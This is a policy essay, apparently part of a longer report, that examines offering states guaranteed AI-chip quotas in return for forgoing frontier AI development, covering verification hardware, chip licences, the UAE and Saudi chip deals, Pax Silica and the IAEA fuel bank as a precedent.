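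American law is moving in this direction. The Chip Security Act, a bill mainly about the location of hardware, had passed committee by July 2026, according to Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying the Stack* (2026). The essay *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that American rules from January 2026 already require chipmakers selling certain chips to China to identify their customers, certify the physical security of the sites and have an outside laboratory confirm the chips' performance.

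Plan A would extend this tracking to nearly every AI chip in the world. Under the scheme described in *Introducing Plan A*, auditors in the chip factories would check that new chips went only to licensed customers. The two governments would trace existing chips and move them to licensed data centres, or "whitesites", and each side's auditors could inspect the other's sites. The project's own Covert Project Supplement estimates that 98.5% of chips could be traced, because the largest data centres are too big to hide and the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would lead to the rest.

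The 98.5% figure is a forecast about an agreement that doesn't exist, and recent smuggling gives some reason to doubt it. Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips smuggled into China made up about 4% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. Sales records would have led inspectors only as far as the smugglers' front companies, so reaching 98.5% would probably have required the Chinese government's help.

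Even if the estimate is right, the remaining 1.5% of the March 2026 stock is about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Plan A can tolerate that many because it calculates that a secret project of this size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Under MIRI's cap of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, that number would be far too high, since those chips could complete a forbidden run in under three hours. The problem is smaller for the imagined state, whose supplier would know where it had delivered each chip.

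### Checking what the chips compute

An operator can already see from billing records how much computing time each project uses. At the speed assumed for the three-day figure, a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP takes about 700,000 H100-hours, or 280,000 if the developer uses faster 8-bit arithmetic. The operator could require an explanation from any project that approached those totals, without seeing its data.

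*Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board, describes a related scheme in which developers would notify a government or an international body before a large training run, and the compute supplier would confirm the notification before giving them access. The Board considers this technically feasible. But a supplier can't tell from chip-hours whether a customer is running a busy chatbot service or training a model, or which accounts are working on the same model.

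The Board suggests fitting existing machines with tamper-detecting devices that measure the chips' energy use and the traffic between them. These meters would add some evidence of how the chips are being used, because chatbot use falls at night, whereas a training run keeps chips busy around the clock. But AI agents that work through the night also keep them busy, and the Board points out that meters can't reveal what a computation contains.

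Finding that out requires records of the work itself. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a way to collect them without giving the auditor the data:

1. Devices called network taps sit on every cable between the cluster and the outside world and compute a fingerprint, or hash, of all the information that passes.
2. The auditor receives the fingerprints, while the operator keeps the original data.
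3. Later, the auditor picks some records and the operator has to produce the data behind them. If anyone has altered the data, it no longer matches its fingerprint.
4. A secure facility analyses the sample, for example by running the job again, and gives the auditor an answer in a form the parties agreed in advance, such as "this was inference on an approved model".

The formula for missing chips also applies to these samples. If 1% of the records came from forbidden work, 300 random checks would give a 95% chance of finding some of it. A state that used only 1% of its 10,000 chips would need 293 days for a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, so an auditor making 300 checks a month would probably catch it in the first month. A run on all the chips would show up in the first few checks, but the auditor would have to check daily to find it in time. The calculation assumes that the taps record everything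 and that the facility can recognise training in the records.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a MIRI working paper, proposes collecting more detailed evidence that would identify every forward pass (each passage of data through a model), when it happened and on what hardware. Further measures, such as wiping the chips' memory and accounting for all their capacity, would make it harder to hide work from the taps. *Article VII* of MIRI's If Anyone Builds It draft treaty would let an international agency combine such methods with resident inspectors and tamper-proof cameras.

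The taps look affordable. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps on a data centre's outside connections would cost less than 0.01% of the site's price, or under $50,000 for a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents at $50,000 each. Tapping the much heavier traffic between the chips would cost 0.2–1.5%, or $1 million to $7.5 million for the same site, and would probably have to rely on random samples. These figures exclude the secure facility and its staff.

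Cankaya and colleagues' full paper leaves others to decide which jobs to allow and to look for undeclared chips elsewhere. A treaty that used fingerprints would therefore still need a list of permitted work and a register of chips.

### Restricting the chips

A supplier could also make forbidden training impractical, and so rely less on detecting it. Slow connections would delay the updates that chips share in conventional training. For a model with 50 billion parameters, at two bytes each, one round of updates is 100 gigabytes. The imagined state's 25 million chatbot users exchange only about 185 megabits per second in total. If connections were limited to that rate, a round would take 72 minutes. Even with a limit ten times higher, each round would take seven minutes.

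Inspectors would allow fast links within a small group of chips and restrict those leading out of it. Kulp and colleagues introduced this arrangement in 2024 as a "fixed set". MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* tested the idea on AI chips and found that such limits affect training and inference differently. It also reports that Amodo, an engineering company, has built a prototype that limits the connections of each tray of chips in a server rack.

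A connection limit would suit hospitals because nobody needs to see patients' data to enforce it. It is weaker against reinforcement learning and training methods that need little communication, and developers have commercial reasons to improve those methods. The parties would therefore have to review the limit regularly.

In 2024, Petrie and colleagues proposed a more ambitious device, the *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*. A secure processor beside the AI chip would check the chip's work against agreed rules and could block a job that broke them. A protective enclosure would guard both against tampering. The guarantee is flexible because the parties could update the rules. If they lowered the training cap from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, the same chips could enforce the new limit.

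The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes next-generation hardware in similar terms. It could prove, or even enforce, any property of a computation without revealing the content, possibly even if a government with physical access to the chips tried to interfere. But the Board found no consensus that such hardware would work between rival states. The most optimistic experts expected production at scale after two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought it impossible. Fitting the devices to enough of the world's chips would take longer. A quota could start sooner, because the supplier would only have to equip the chips it delivered.

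A simpler restriction is a renewable licence. The chip runs only while it holds a valid cryptographic licence, which the issuer can decline to renew. According to Alvarez & Marsal, the Chip Security Act's sponsor has described a future system like this, although it goes beyond the text of the bill. The firm compares it to the licences that already control chip-design software. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Plan A would eventually let either the United States or China halt the chips in any registered data centre, and would use cruder kill switches until the technology was ready.

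The length of a licence determines how much computing a state could do after breaking the agreement:

FLOP before expiry = chips × 3.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> × days left.

With 30 days left on their licence, the imagined state's 10,000 chips could perform about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, ten times MIRI's limit. With two days left, they could perform 6.8 × 10<sup>23</sup>, which is below the limit. A two-day licence is therefore a much better safeguard, but a weekend-long fault at the issuer could shut down every hospital's AI.

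### Oxford's findings on feasibility

The most systematic assessment of whether states could verify an AI agreement is by Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report led by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. To keep their conclusions robust, they make four pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers will be able to train large models across many sites with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors will have to cover small data centres too.
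- Better algorithms may quickly increase what a given amount of compute can do.
- Armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
- Future treaties may have to regulate even that secret work in detail.

Under these assumptions, the report concludes that states could not have verified rules on data-centre computations in 2025, but could do so after five years of serious effort. One workable scheme would need narrow-purpose verification hardware in the data centres, plus a facility that all sides had checked and trusted to analyse confidential records. The abstract describes the cost only as "major investments".

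Agreements to share AI chips are easier to verify, in their assessment. States could verify these already, but only if the supplier can tolerate the risk of misuse. A quota limited to permitted uses combines such an agreement with one restricting how the chips are used. The parties could confirm today that the supplier had delivered 10,000 chips, but a distrustful supplier would have to wait years for proof that the state had used them only for permitted work.

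Harack and colleagues are most confident about agreements to pool resources, because members of a common institution normally have enough information to see that nobody is misusing the resources. This favours a jointly run facility over delivering chips to states, at least until the verification hardware exists.

Other estimates of the preparation time differ widely. *Introducing Plan A* says the monitoring technology for whitesites would take one or two years, which is as fast as the UN Board's most optimistic experts expected. Building a complete site would test these estimates better than collecting more opinions. IFP, an American think tank, recommends building a fully verifiable data centre and funding verification research.

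A small state's hosted quota would be easier to verify than the agreements Harack and colleagues consider, because all its chips would be at declared sites where the operator's staff worked every day. The last two assumptions would matter only if the state's army or intelligence service used the quota. Keeping military work on other computers would simplify inspections and spare the state some awkward disclosures, provided those computers were too few for a forbidden run.

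### G42's Regulated Technology Environment

Some operators have already accepted close supervision in return for American chips. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, uses a set of controls called a Regulated Technology Environment, which it developed with the American and Emirati governments. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers American export controls, has cited these controls as a model for future licence conditions, according to Alvarez & Marsal. King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia runs a supercomputer under similar conditions.

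Alvarez & Marsal describe how such an environment should work. The operator screens users' identities and affiliations before they can log in. It authorises specific projects rather than general access, and treats remote users as strictly as visitors to the building. Staff keep an inventory by serial number and control the export of trained models' weights, and the operator must report anomalies. At the most sensitive sites, an outside consultant approved by the US Commerce Department monitors compliance, and the reports go to the US government.

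The firm discloses its interest in this account. Its team helped design G42's environment while working for another company, and it is now the approved consultant at KAUST. Its paper recommends making such outside monitoring a permanent part of the system, which would create more work for firms like it.

The paper's evidence is also stronger on performance than on security. KAUST's machine is the fastest supercomputer in the Middle East, and G42 has released Jais 2, a leading Arabic language model. These successes show that researchers can do good work under the controls, but not how often the controls would stop a forbidden job. The paper doesn't report any inspection results or how many projects were refused.

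Unlike a compute bargain, G42's controls also allow the company to train large models, such as Jais 2, because they are meant to stop American technology from reaching adversaries. To adapt them for the imagined state, the operator would have to add a training cap to the conditions for approving a project, and check the hours each project used against that cap.

Alvarez & Marsal estimate that a large programme starting from nothing needs 12 to 36 months to set up the full system, and that the system accounts for a single-digit percentage of the programme's total cost. For a $500 million quota, each percentage point is $5 million. Finding staff is harder than finding money, because few people know export law, cloud engineering and AI security well enough. The imagined state might wait two years for a grid connection anyway, and could train people in the meantime.

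The firm calls G42 and KAUST "flagship proofs, not yet a population". Both had support from heads of state, years to plan and individually negotiated licences. The firm also concedes that verifying how customers use the chips is only partly solved. An approved customer may serve people the operator never sees, and AI agents that call on other agents are hard to track with ordinary monitoring. A national quota would face both problems, since nearly all its users would be customers of some ministry or company.

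### Secrecy and the off-switch

A government that accepts these safeguards gives foreigners information about its hospitals, companies and perhaps its army. Defenders of Plan A reply that chip controls are ordinary industrial regulation. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares them with the American rules for addictive medicines. It concedes that those rules cause doctors and patients a lot of trouble, including extra forms and occasional severe shortages, but argues that they barely raise prices and haven't created a surveillance state. It guesses that Plan A's rules would add a few per cent to the price of chips. The comparison is a fair answer to citizens who worry about registering a laptop, but it doesn't address a health ministry's concerns about foreign inspection of its own data centre.

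The fingerprinting design suits the ministry better because patients' records stay with the operator and the auditor learns only the agreed result. But whoever built the chips in the facility that analyses the samples might have hidden a way to copy the data. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on the same design, proposes running each check on several machines and comparing the results. Physical monitoring would guard against leaks, and both sides would have to trust only simple analogue components that they could inspect. Mathematical proofs that reveal nothing but the answer might eventually replace the repeated checks.

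Confidential computing, which the newest AI chips already support, offers a simpler version. An evaluator can run an agreed test on a model without seeing its weights and without the developer seeing the test. The UN Board warns that some governments may be able to break it. That would matter a great deal to an intelligence agency, but less to a hospital that mainly wants to keep scans away from the cloud company's staff.

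Even good privacy technology reveals some information, and the Board notes that the location or capacity of a country's computers can be sensitive. A small state may also lack engineers who can examine the monitoring equipment, and would then have to trust the supplier or pay independent experts. But the monitoring would also benefit the state, because the meters that showed how it used its chips would show whether the supplier had delivered the promised hours.

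The off-switch is harder for states to accept. In June 2026 an American order required Anthropic to suspend two of its models for all foreign nationals. Alvarez & Marsal report that the company couldn't reliably identify its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone the same day. Approved users have since begun to regain access. Alvarez & Marsal conclude that computers on a customer's own premises are safer from such orders. A renewable licence would remove that protection, because the issuer could stop the chips wherever they were.

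Under Plan A, only the United States and China would control the switch. Other countries would receive a share of compute, but *Introducing Plan A* describes them as observers who don't quite have a vote. The imagined state could reasonably ask for more, such as an arbitrator who must approve any refusal to renew a licence, or the option to renew through any one of several issuers. Both arrangements would protect it from a supplier acting alone, but would also slow the response to a real violation.

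Giving chips licences of different lengths would avoid some of this conflict. If 300 of the 10,000 chips ran essential services on 30-day licences and the rest had two-day licences, the state could perform at most about 9.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP after the supplier stopped renewing them, just under MIRI's cap. The hospitals would have up to a month to settle a dispute or find other capacity. At the faster 8-bit rate, however, the same licences would allow 2.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. To enforce such a low cap, the supplier would have to renew most licences daily and give the longer ones to fewer than 300 chips.

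## Would states accept compute in place of frontier development?

A few governments have already accepted strict supervision to get American chips, though inspectors, audits and a foreign off-switch are a lot to ask. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have the best-known agreements. Neither country has announced any promise to forgo frontier AI development, so the agreements show how much states will concede for compute, but not whether they would give up frontier development.

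### The Gulf agreements

*U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) traces the UAE's arrangement to April 2024, when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Abu Dhabi company G42. The two companies signed an agreement that the American and UAE governments had helped negotiate. It required G42 to exclude Chinese customers, and a breach could lead to financial penalties and arbitration in London. G42 also removed its Huawei equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese technology companies, although the agreement required neither. In September 2024 the American government approved advanced chips for a G42-owned data centre where Microsoft runs the cloud.

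The plans grew much larger in May 2025, when a preliminary agreement reportedly allowed the UAE to import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips a year. G42 would get 100,000 of them, and American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle would install the other 400,000 in their own systems there. The GB300, the Blackwell chip planned for the first site, is about two and a half times as fast as an H100. One year's deliveries to G42 would therefore equal about 250,000 H100s, or 25 times the imagined state's opening quota. Those chips could repeat a training run the size of Grok 4's in about two months.

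Saudi Arabia's agreements began with 18,000 GB300 chips for Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's Public Investment Fund. Humain would run these chips itself, while Amazon would run a separate "AI Zone" in which it and Humain planned to invest more than $5 billion. Chavez expected the export licences for both countries to ban Chinese technology and personnel and to require logs, audits and American inspection rights. But in October 2025 Saudi Arabia had no published security agreement comparable to the one between Microsoft and G42.

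The chips have arrived slowly. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each for G42 and Humain. G42's allotment was about a third of what it had expected to receive each year. The UAE's approval depended on security assurances and G42's controls, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE a ‘great American ally’, says US official* (2026), and the first batch arrived in May 2026, a year after the two governments announced the partnership. The Emirati ambassador said at the time that the first 200 megawatts of the new Abu Dhabi campus would come online "very soon". In October The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) reported that they were still expected by the end of the year, but that it was unclear how far the work had progressed. At the power rates used earlier, 200 megawatts would run 125,000 to 180,000 H100-equivalents.

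Saudi Arabia's newest agreement would also give a large share of the computing capacity to an American user. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that Humain will install about 6,000 Blackwell chips from late 2026 and about 21,000 of Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin chips from mid-2027. An unnamed American client would use 50 of the 84 megawatts. The Vera Rubin installation still depends on final agreements.

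| | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Plan announced or reported in 2025 | Up to 500,000 chips a year | 18,000 chips at first, then hundreds of thousands over five years |
| Local operator | G42, with 100,000 chips a year | Humain, with the first 18,000 |
| American operators | Microsoft, Oracle and others, with 400,000 chips a year | Amazon, in a separate zone |
| American approval, November 2025 | Up to 35,000 GB300-equivalents for G42 | Up to 35,000 GB300-equivalents for Humain |
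| Position in late 2026 | First batch delivered in May; first 200 megawatts due by the end of the year | 6,000 more chips due from late 2026 and 21,000 from mid-2027 |
| Announced promise to forgo frontier AI | None | None |

In July 2026 the United States began letting Emirati government agencies and approved companies import AI chips without a licence (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). The official notice justifies the change by citing the UAE's military cooperation against Iran, its investments in the United States and its own export controls. It does not mention limiting the UAE's training runs.

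Eight American companies are approved, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* names the two approved Emirati companies as G42 and its subsidiary Core42. Their approval lasts only 270 days, and they must apply again unless they become American companies by 6 April 2027. Everyone else in the UAE, including other state-owned companies, still needs a licence. So even this favoured ally has permission to buy but no guaranteed quantity, and its main AI company could lose that permission within a year.

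Both countries also intend to train models. Saudi officials have described Humain's first cluster as a sovereign asset for training national models, and G42 has already released Jais 2. In January 2025, Dennis and colleagues counted the UAE among the countries with companies pursuing frontier capabilities.

The UAE let the United States influence its suppliers, its customers and the security of its data centres, and promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. But these concessions mostly keep American technology away from China and bring money to American companies. Such deals also make it harder to bargain for restraint, because a government that can get 35,000 chips by excluding Huawei has little reason to give up frontier AI for 10,000. A supplier that wanted restraint would have to offer something the existing deals lack, such as a guaranteed quantity, or make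 restraint a condition of every sale, as MIRI's draft treaty does.

### Pax Silica

The United States also launched a wider coalition, Pax Silica, in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI. The original *Pax Silica Declaration* calls a reliable supply chain "indispensable" to the members' economic security. By the summer of 2026 the group had 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, which also notes criticism that the group is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States.

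Ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE and the United Kingdom. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints the full text. The signatories agree that they should protect sensitive technologies and the ports, power systems and networks that AI supply chains depend on. They also resolve to set up working groups. The American announcement proposes five, on subjects such as the use of AI in important industries and the security of advanced systems. The declaration contains no compute quota or limit on training.

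The signatories of the Pax Silica Declaration also want economic growth led by "super intelligence", which a footnote explains is some participants' term for artificial intelligence. When India joined in February, the Indian and American governments promised regulation that favours innovation. The American announcement, reprinted in News India Times' *United States and India sign Pax Silica Declaration* (2026), contrasted this with "fear-based" rules elsewhere. A supplier could still use the coalition's working groups to negotiate a compute bargain, but it would be asking members to forgo frontier development, which is nearly the opposite of what they joined to do.

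Membership doesn't guarantee chips either. On 16 November, the day after the signing, the US Commerce Department released a new rule on advanced chips. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that exports of these chips to Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, except for certain parties linked to the United States. Some Israeli chip designers face immediate disruption because they can't qualify for the status that would let factories release their chips without a licence. Singapore and Israel had both signed the declaration. A state considering a compute bargain would notice that signing gave them little protection, and would want the supplier to be legally bound to deliver.

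The same rule sets a useful legal precedent by requiring a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies remote access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". American regulators calculate these units by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s.

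National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that a foreign data centre needs American authorisation to start selling this much computing power to Chinese companies, even if its chips are already installed. The United States thus claims a legal right to restrict who may use chips it has already exported. A compute bargain could similarly restrict what the chips are used for, but the recipient state would have agreed to the restriction and received something in return.

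### What states want from "sovereign AI"

Many governments are paying for their own AI. CNAS's index of state-backed projects, which covers models and data centres, is good evidence of what governments want. It is weaker evidence of what they would lose under a bargain, because most of the projects are far from the frontier. A government that pays for a data centre full of Nvidia chips gains some control over its data but still depends on an American supplier.

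"Sovereign AI" can mean keeping hospital records under national law, keeping a public service running during a foreign crisis, having a model that works well in the national language, or competing with OpenAI. A compute quota with some of the chips located in the country could meet the first two goals. The language goal would depend on the training cap and on access to good open models. Only competing with OpenAI directly conflicts with forgoing frontier AI.

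Remarks from the Gulf suggest that the first two matter a great deal. In The National's *UAE doubles down on US tech and AI ambitions amid Iran war* (2026), Eric Leandri, chief executive of the Emirati infrastructure company Aleria, said that most of its work did not need sovereign AI, but that the 30% that did was the most critical. Leandri sells such systems and was speaking loosely, so the figure is only a rough guide. If the imagined state kept 30% of its chips at home, it would have 3,000 there and 7,000 hosted abroad. The 3,000 could complete a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about ten days, so keeping even this share at home would make inspections necessary under a low cap.

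Aleria's plans show that sovereign AI can rely partly on computing power abroad. According to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's Aleria to deploy sovereign AI* (2026), the company is sending 28 racks of Vera Rubin machines to the UAE and putting 8,640 chips in the United States, with plans for 16,000. Its infrastructure at the two sites serves both training and inference.

Some leaders want more than this. In September 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, called for countries outside the United States and China to pool their compute. By Epoch AI's figures, these countries have about 3.6 million H100-equivalents, although American and Chinese companies run most of the public cloud sites there. Abecassis and colleagues argue that pooled capacity could be enough for a frontier model, so Macron's plan would compete with a compute bargain for the same members. France has a particular reason to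 prefer pooling, since it is another country where Dennis and colleagues see companies pursuing frontier capabilities. Countries without such a company might join the pool mainly for cheap and reliable access, which a good quota could give them sooner.

### The nuclear fuel bank in Kazakhstan

Diplomats have tried guaranteeing supply before, with reactor fuel. The plants that enrich uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs, so the nuclear powers wanted fewer countries to build them. One idea was to promise fuel to any country worried about losing its supply. The IAEA now owns a reserve for this purpose at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Kazakhstan.

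The reserve holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough to run one large reactor of the most common type for about three years. The world has more than 400 reactors, so the reserve could cover only a small interruption in supply. Donors gave $150 million to set it up and run it for 20 years. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, contributed $50 million of this, and the UAE was among the governments that paid for the rest. The fuel arrived in late 2019.

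A state has to meet several conditions to buy from the bank:

- Its normal supply has stopped for reasons that aren't technical or commercial, and it can't get fuel from the market or from another government.
- It accepts IAEA inspections of all its nuclear material, and the agency has found no diversion and has no open case against it.
- It pays the market price in advance, uses the uranium only to make reactor fuel, and doesn't enrich it further or pass it on without the agency's consent.

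States do not have to give up enrichment to use the IAEA's fuel bank. When the IAEA's board approved the bank in December 2010, its resolution protected every member's right to develop its own fuel production. Without that protection, the bank might not have been approved. In 2004, President George W. Bush had proposed denying enrichment technology to countries that did not already have working plants. Many states without nuclear weapons saw this as further discrimination, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty already let five countries keep theirs. They feared that a few suppliers would form a cartel, and that accepting guaranteed fuel would weaken their treaty right to peaceful nuclear technology. Even with the right to produce fuel protected, Argentina, Brazil, Ecuador, South Africa, Tunisia and Venezuela abstained in 2010. Argentina and Brazil had enrichment programmes, and South Africa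 had once had one.

No state is known to have drawn on the bank, and none has publicly given up enrichment because of it. The bank may have gone unused only because the fuel market has worked, but the lack of states giving up enrichment is more discouraging for a compute bargain. Iran, for example, continued to enrich. In the 1970s it had bought a stake in Eurodif, an enrichment company based in France that was effectively jointly run, but it received no enriched uranium from Eurodif after the 1979 revolution, when its relations with France collapsed. Iranian officials have cited that experience as a reason to enrich at home.

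The UAE, by contrast, made a binding promise to give up enrichment and reprocessing (the recovery of plutonium from used fuel) in its 2009 nuclear agreement with the United States, before the fuel bank existed. It had neither kind of plant, so it gave up only the option of building them. In return it gained American cooperation and international confidence in its plan for power reactors, which South Korean companies then built at Barakah. The agreement also promised the UAE terms no less favourable than those the United States gave any other non-nuclear state in the Middle East. If the United States let a neighbour enrich, the UAE could ask to renegotiate.

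The UAE's 2009 nuclear agreement is a better model for a compute bargain than the nuclear fuel bank, because it helped a country start an industry, while the fuel bank insures countries that already have a supplier. A compute quota could also be useful from the first day. A clause promising equal terms would help states that sign early, which might otherwise worry that a neighbour would hold out for twice as many chips.

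Insuring a supply of compute also costs more than insuring a supply of uranium. Uranium in a sealed cylinder will still be usable in 20 years, but chips lose most of their value in about five. Keeping 10,000 H100-equivalents idle for one state would cost about $100 million a year in replacement chips, compared with $7.5 million a year for the entire fuel bank. A compute bank would therefore have to let paying customers use its chips until a member needed them.

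### Objections to paying for restraint with compute

Dennis and colleagues raise five objections to sharing the benefits of AI, all of which apply to compute. One is that sharing may be unnecessary because markets will spread AI anyway. People in more than 150 countries have downloaded Meta's free language models, and the price of using leading models keeps falling. But leading models are still expensive for poorer users. Dennis and colleagues calculated that a month of moderate use of an advanced model cost $18, or 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia.

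The objection is right about cost for a middle-income country. The imagined state's quota would cost about $2 per person a year, so its government could buy the chips itself. But it can't buy an assurance that the exporter will allow next year's delivery, as Singapore learned in November. The best reply is therefore that a quota adds certainty, which is true only if the supplier gives up some of its freedom to refuse.

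Sharing compute may also be unworkable, because governments would have to keep paying for foreigners. Rich countries have long had a target of giving 0.7% of their national income in aid, but only five of 31 exceeded it in 2023, so recipients would have good reason to doubt a promise of chips. About a third of the world's people also lack reliable internet access, and many countries would need networks and training before they could use a quota fully. But donors of ordinary aid get no enforceable promise in return, whereas compute suppliers would get a state's commitment to forgo frontier AI and would lose it if they stopped deliveries. The sums are also small compared with private spending. Amazon and Anthropic's New Carlisle site alone cost as much as 70 quotas of $500 million each.

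The objection about risk is that more people could misuse powerful systems and more developers could compete, which might push all of them to skip safety tests. A bargain that includes restraint directly addresses the concern about competition, because the state receives compute on condition that it forgoes frontier development. Misuse is harder to address, because the state could misuse an existing model without training anything. Dennis and colleagues suggest letting cloud providers classify their customers' work, and giving people access to a model through an interface that limits how far they can modify it. Both measures suit a hosted reserve much better than chips kept on the state's own premises.

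Leading states might also refuse to share for strategic reasons. Dennis and colleagues expect this reluctance to be greatest when AI matters most strategically, which is also when a supplier would most want other states to show restraint. The July notice on the UAE already requires that exports not compromise data centre construction in the United States. But strategic motives can also favour sharing. Washington approved tens of thousands of chips for the Gulf largely because it wanted the region to use American technology instead of Chinese. These motives could undermine a compute bargain by sending chips to military allies, whether or not they showed restraint, and leaving little for a neutral country that did.

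The last objection is that powerful states could use shared benefits to coerce weaker ones. Dennis and colleagues note that a country that wants self-determination may see this pressure as a harm, while the supplier may see it as an advantage. G42, for example, must become American or reapply for permission to receive chips, and either choice gives the American government a large say in the company's future. A state that had dismantled its own programme would be even more exposed, since it would have no domestic alternative if the supplier added a demand about trade or military bases.

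States that depend on American chips are already exposed to pressure from a supplier that can cut them off, because the United States can change its export rules in a day. A treaty that listed the permitted reasons for a cutoff, and left the decision to an arbitrator, would expose them less. Without those limits, the objection that the supplier could use compute as leverage would be sound. The state should also be free to resume frontier development if the supplier stops delivering for a reason not on the list, so that the supplier can't hold the state to its restraint without providing the compute.

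### Which states would say yes?

The answer depends mostly on how likely a state thinks it is to succeed at the frontier. In rough terms,

value of the option given up = chance of success × value of success after costs.

Suppose a successful frontier programme would be worth $50 billion to the imagined state, a tenth of its yearly GDP. If the government puts its chance of success at 0.1%, the option to try is worth $50 million, a tenth of the value of a $500 million compute quota. At 1% the two are worth the same, and at 10% the option is worth $5 billion, ten times the quota. These figures are invented, but CNAS judges that only a handful of countries could build competitive frontier models, which suggests that most governments, if realistic, would put their chances near the low end.

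Governments may not be realistic about their prospects in frontier AI, and some value keeping the option to develop it for reasons of pride or security. Giving up uranium enrichment was easier for the UAE than it would have been for Brazil, which had a programme and scientists who would have defended it. AI would probably be similar. A state that has never funded a large model has nobody to object when the government signs, whereas South Korea has already funded one and has engineers, companies and voters who could oppose the deal. The supplier would do best to approach states before they start national programmes, and to ask for a renewable promise of about five years instead of a permanent one. Five years matches the life of the chips and gives both sides a date to review the exchange.

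A compute quota alone is unlikely to be enough for France, South Korea or the UAE. They could gain more from a vote on the rules, early access to frontier models or a share in a joint project, which Justen would call power-sharing. Even those might not be enough for China, because it would have to trust its main rival to honour the agreement. France, South Korea or the UAE might accept a milder promise, such as developing frontier models only within the joint project. That would leave their scientists with work to do and reduce the number of separate frontier programmes.

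China might also make a better offer than the United States to states with no programme. It could provide chips, cloud services and open models without asking them to forgo frontier development, and O'Keefe expects its conditions to be lighter. Chavez warns that China's progress in chips and cloud computing may be leaving the United States less time to form such partnerships. However, China's supply of compute is still limited. Giving a hundred states 10,000 H100-equivalents each would take a million, which is about 7% of the compute in the United States but roughly half of the compute in China.

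China could more easily make generous offers to ten important states, which would take about 5% of its stock of chips. It could also supply models that people can download for free. But the November rule makes it harder for Chinese companies to use foreign data centres, so they may need more of the chips at home. A Chinese offer would still help a state ask Washington for more chips or fewer conditions, even if the state didn't accept it.

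The Gulf deals would make this kind of bargaining difficult, because the American conditions exclude Chinese equipment. The Emirati ambassador said in May that his country was "not hedging". A state that forgoes frontier AI and also agrees to use only American technology makes two concessions, and should ask for something in return for each. If the supplier's aim is to limit frontier training, it could drop the demand for exclusivity and let the state keep a second source for its ordinary services, as long as inspectors could count those chips too. The United States and China could also supply the quotas jointly. Neither could then win a state over by offering chips without requiring restraint, although the state could no longer play one against the other.
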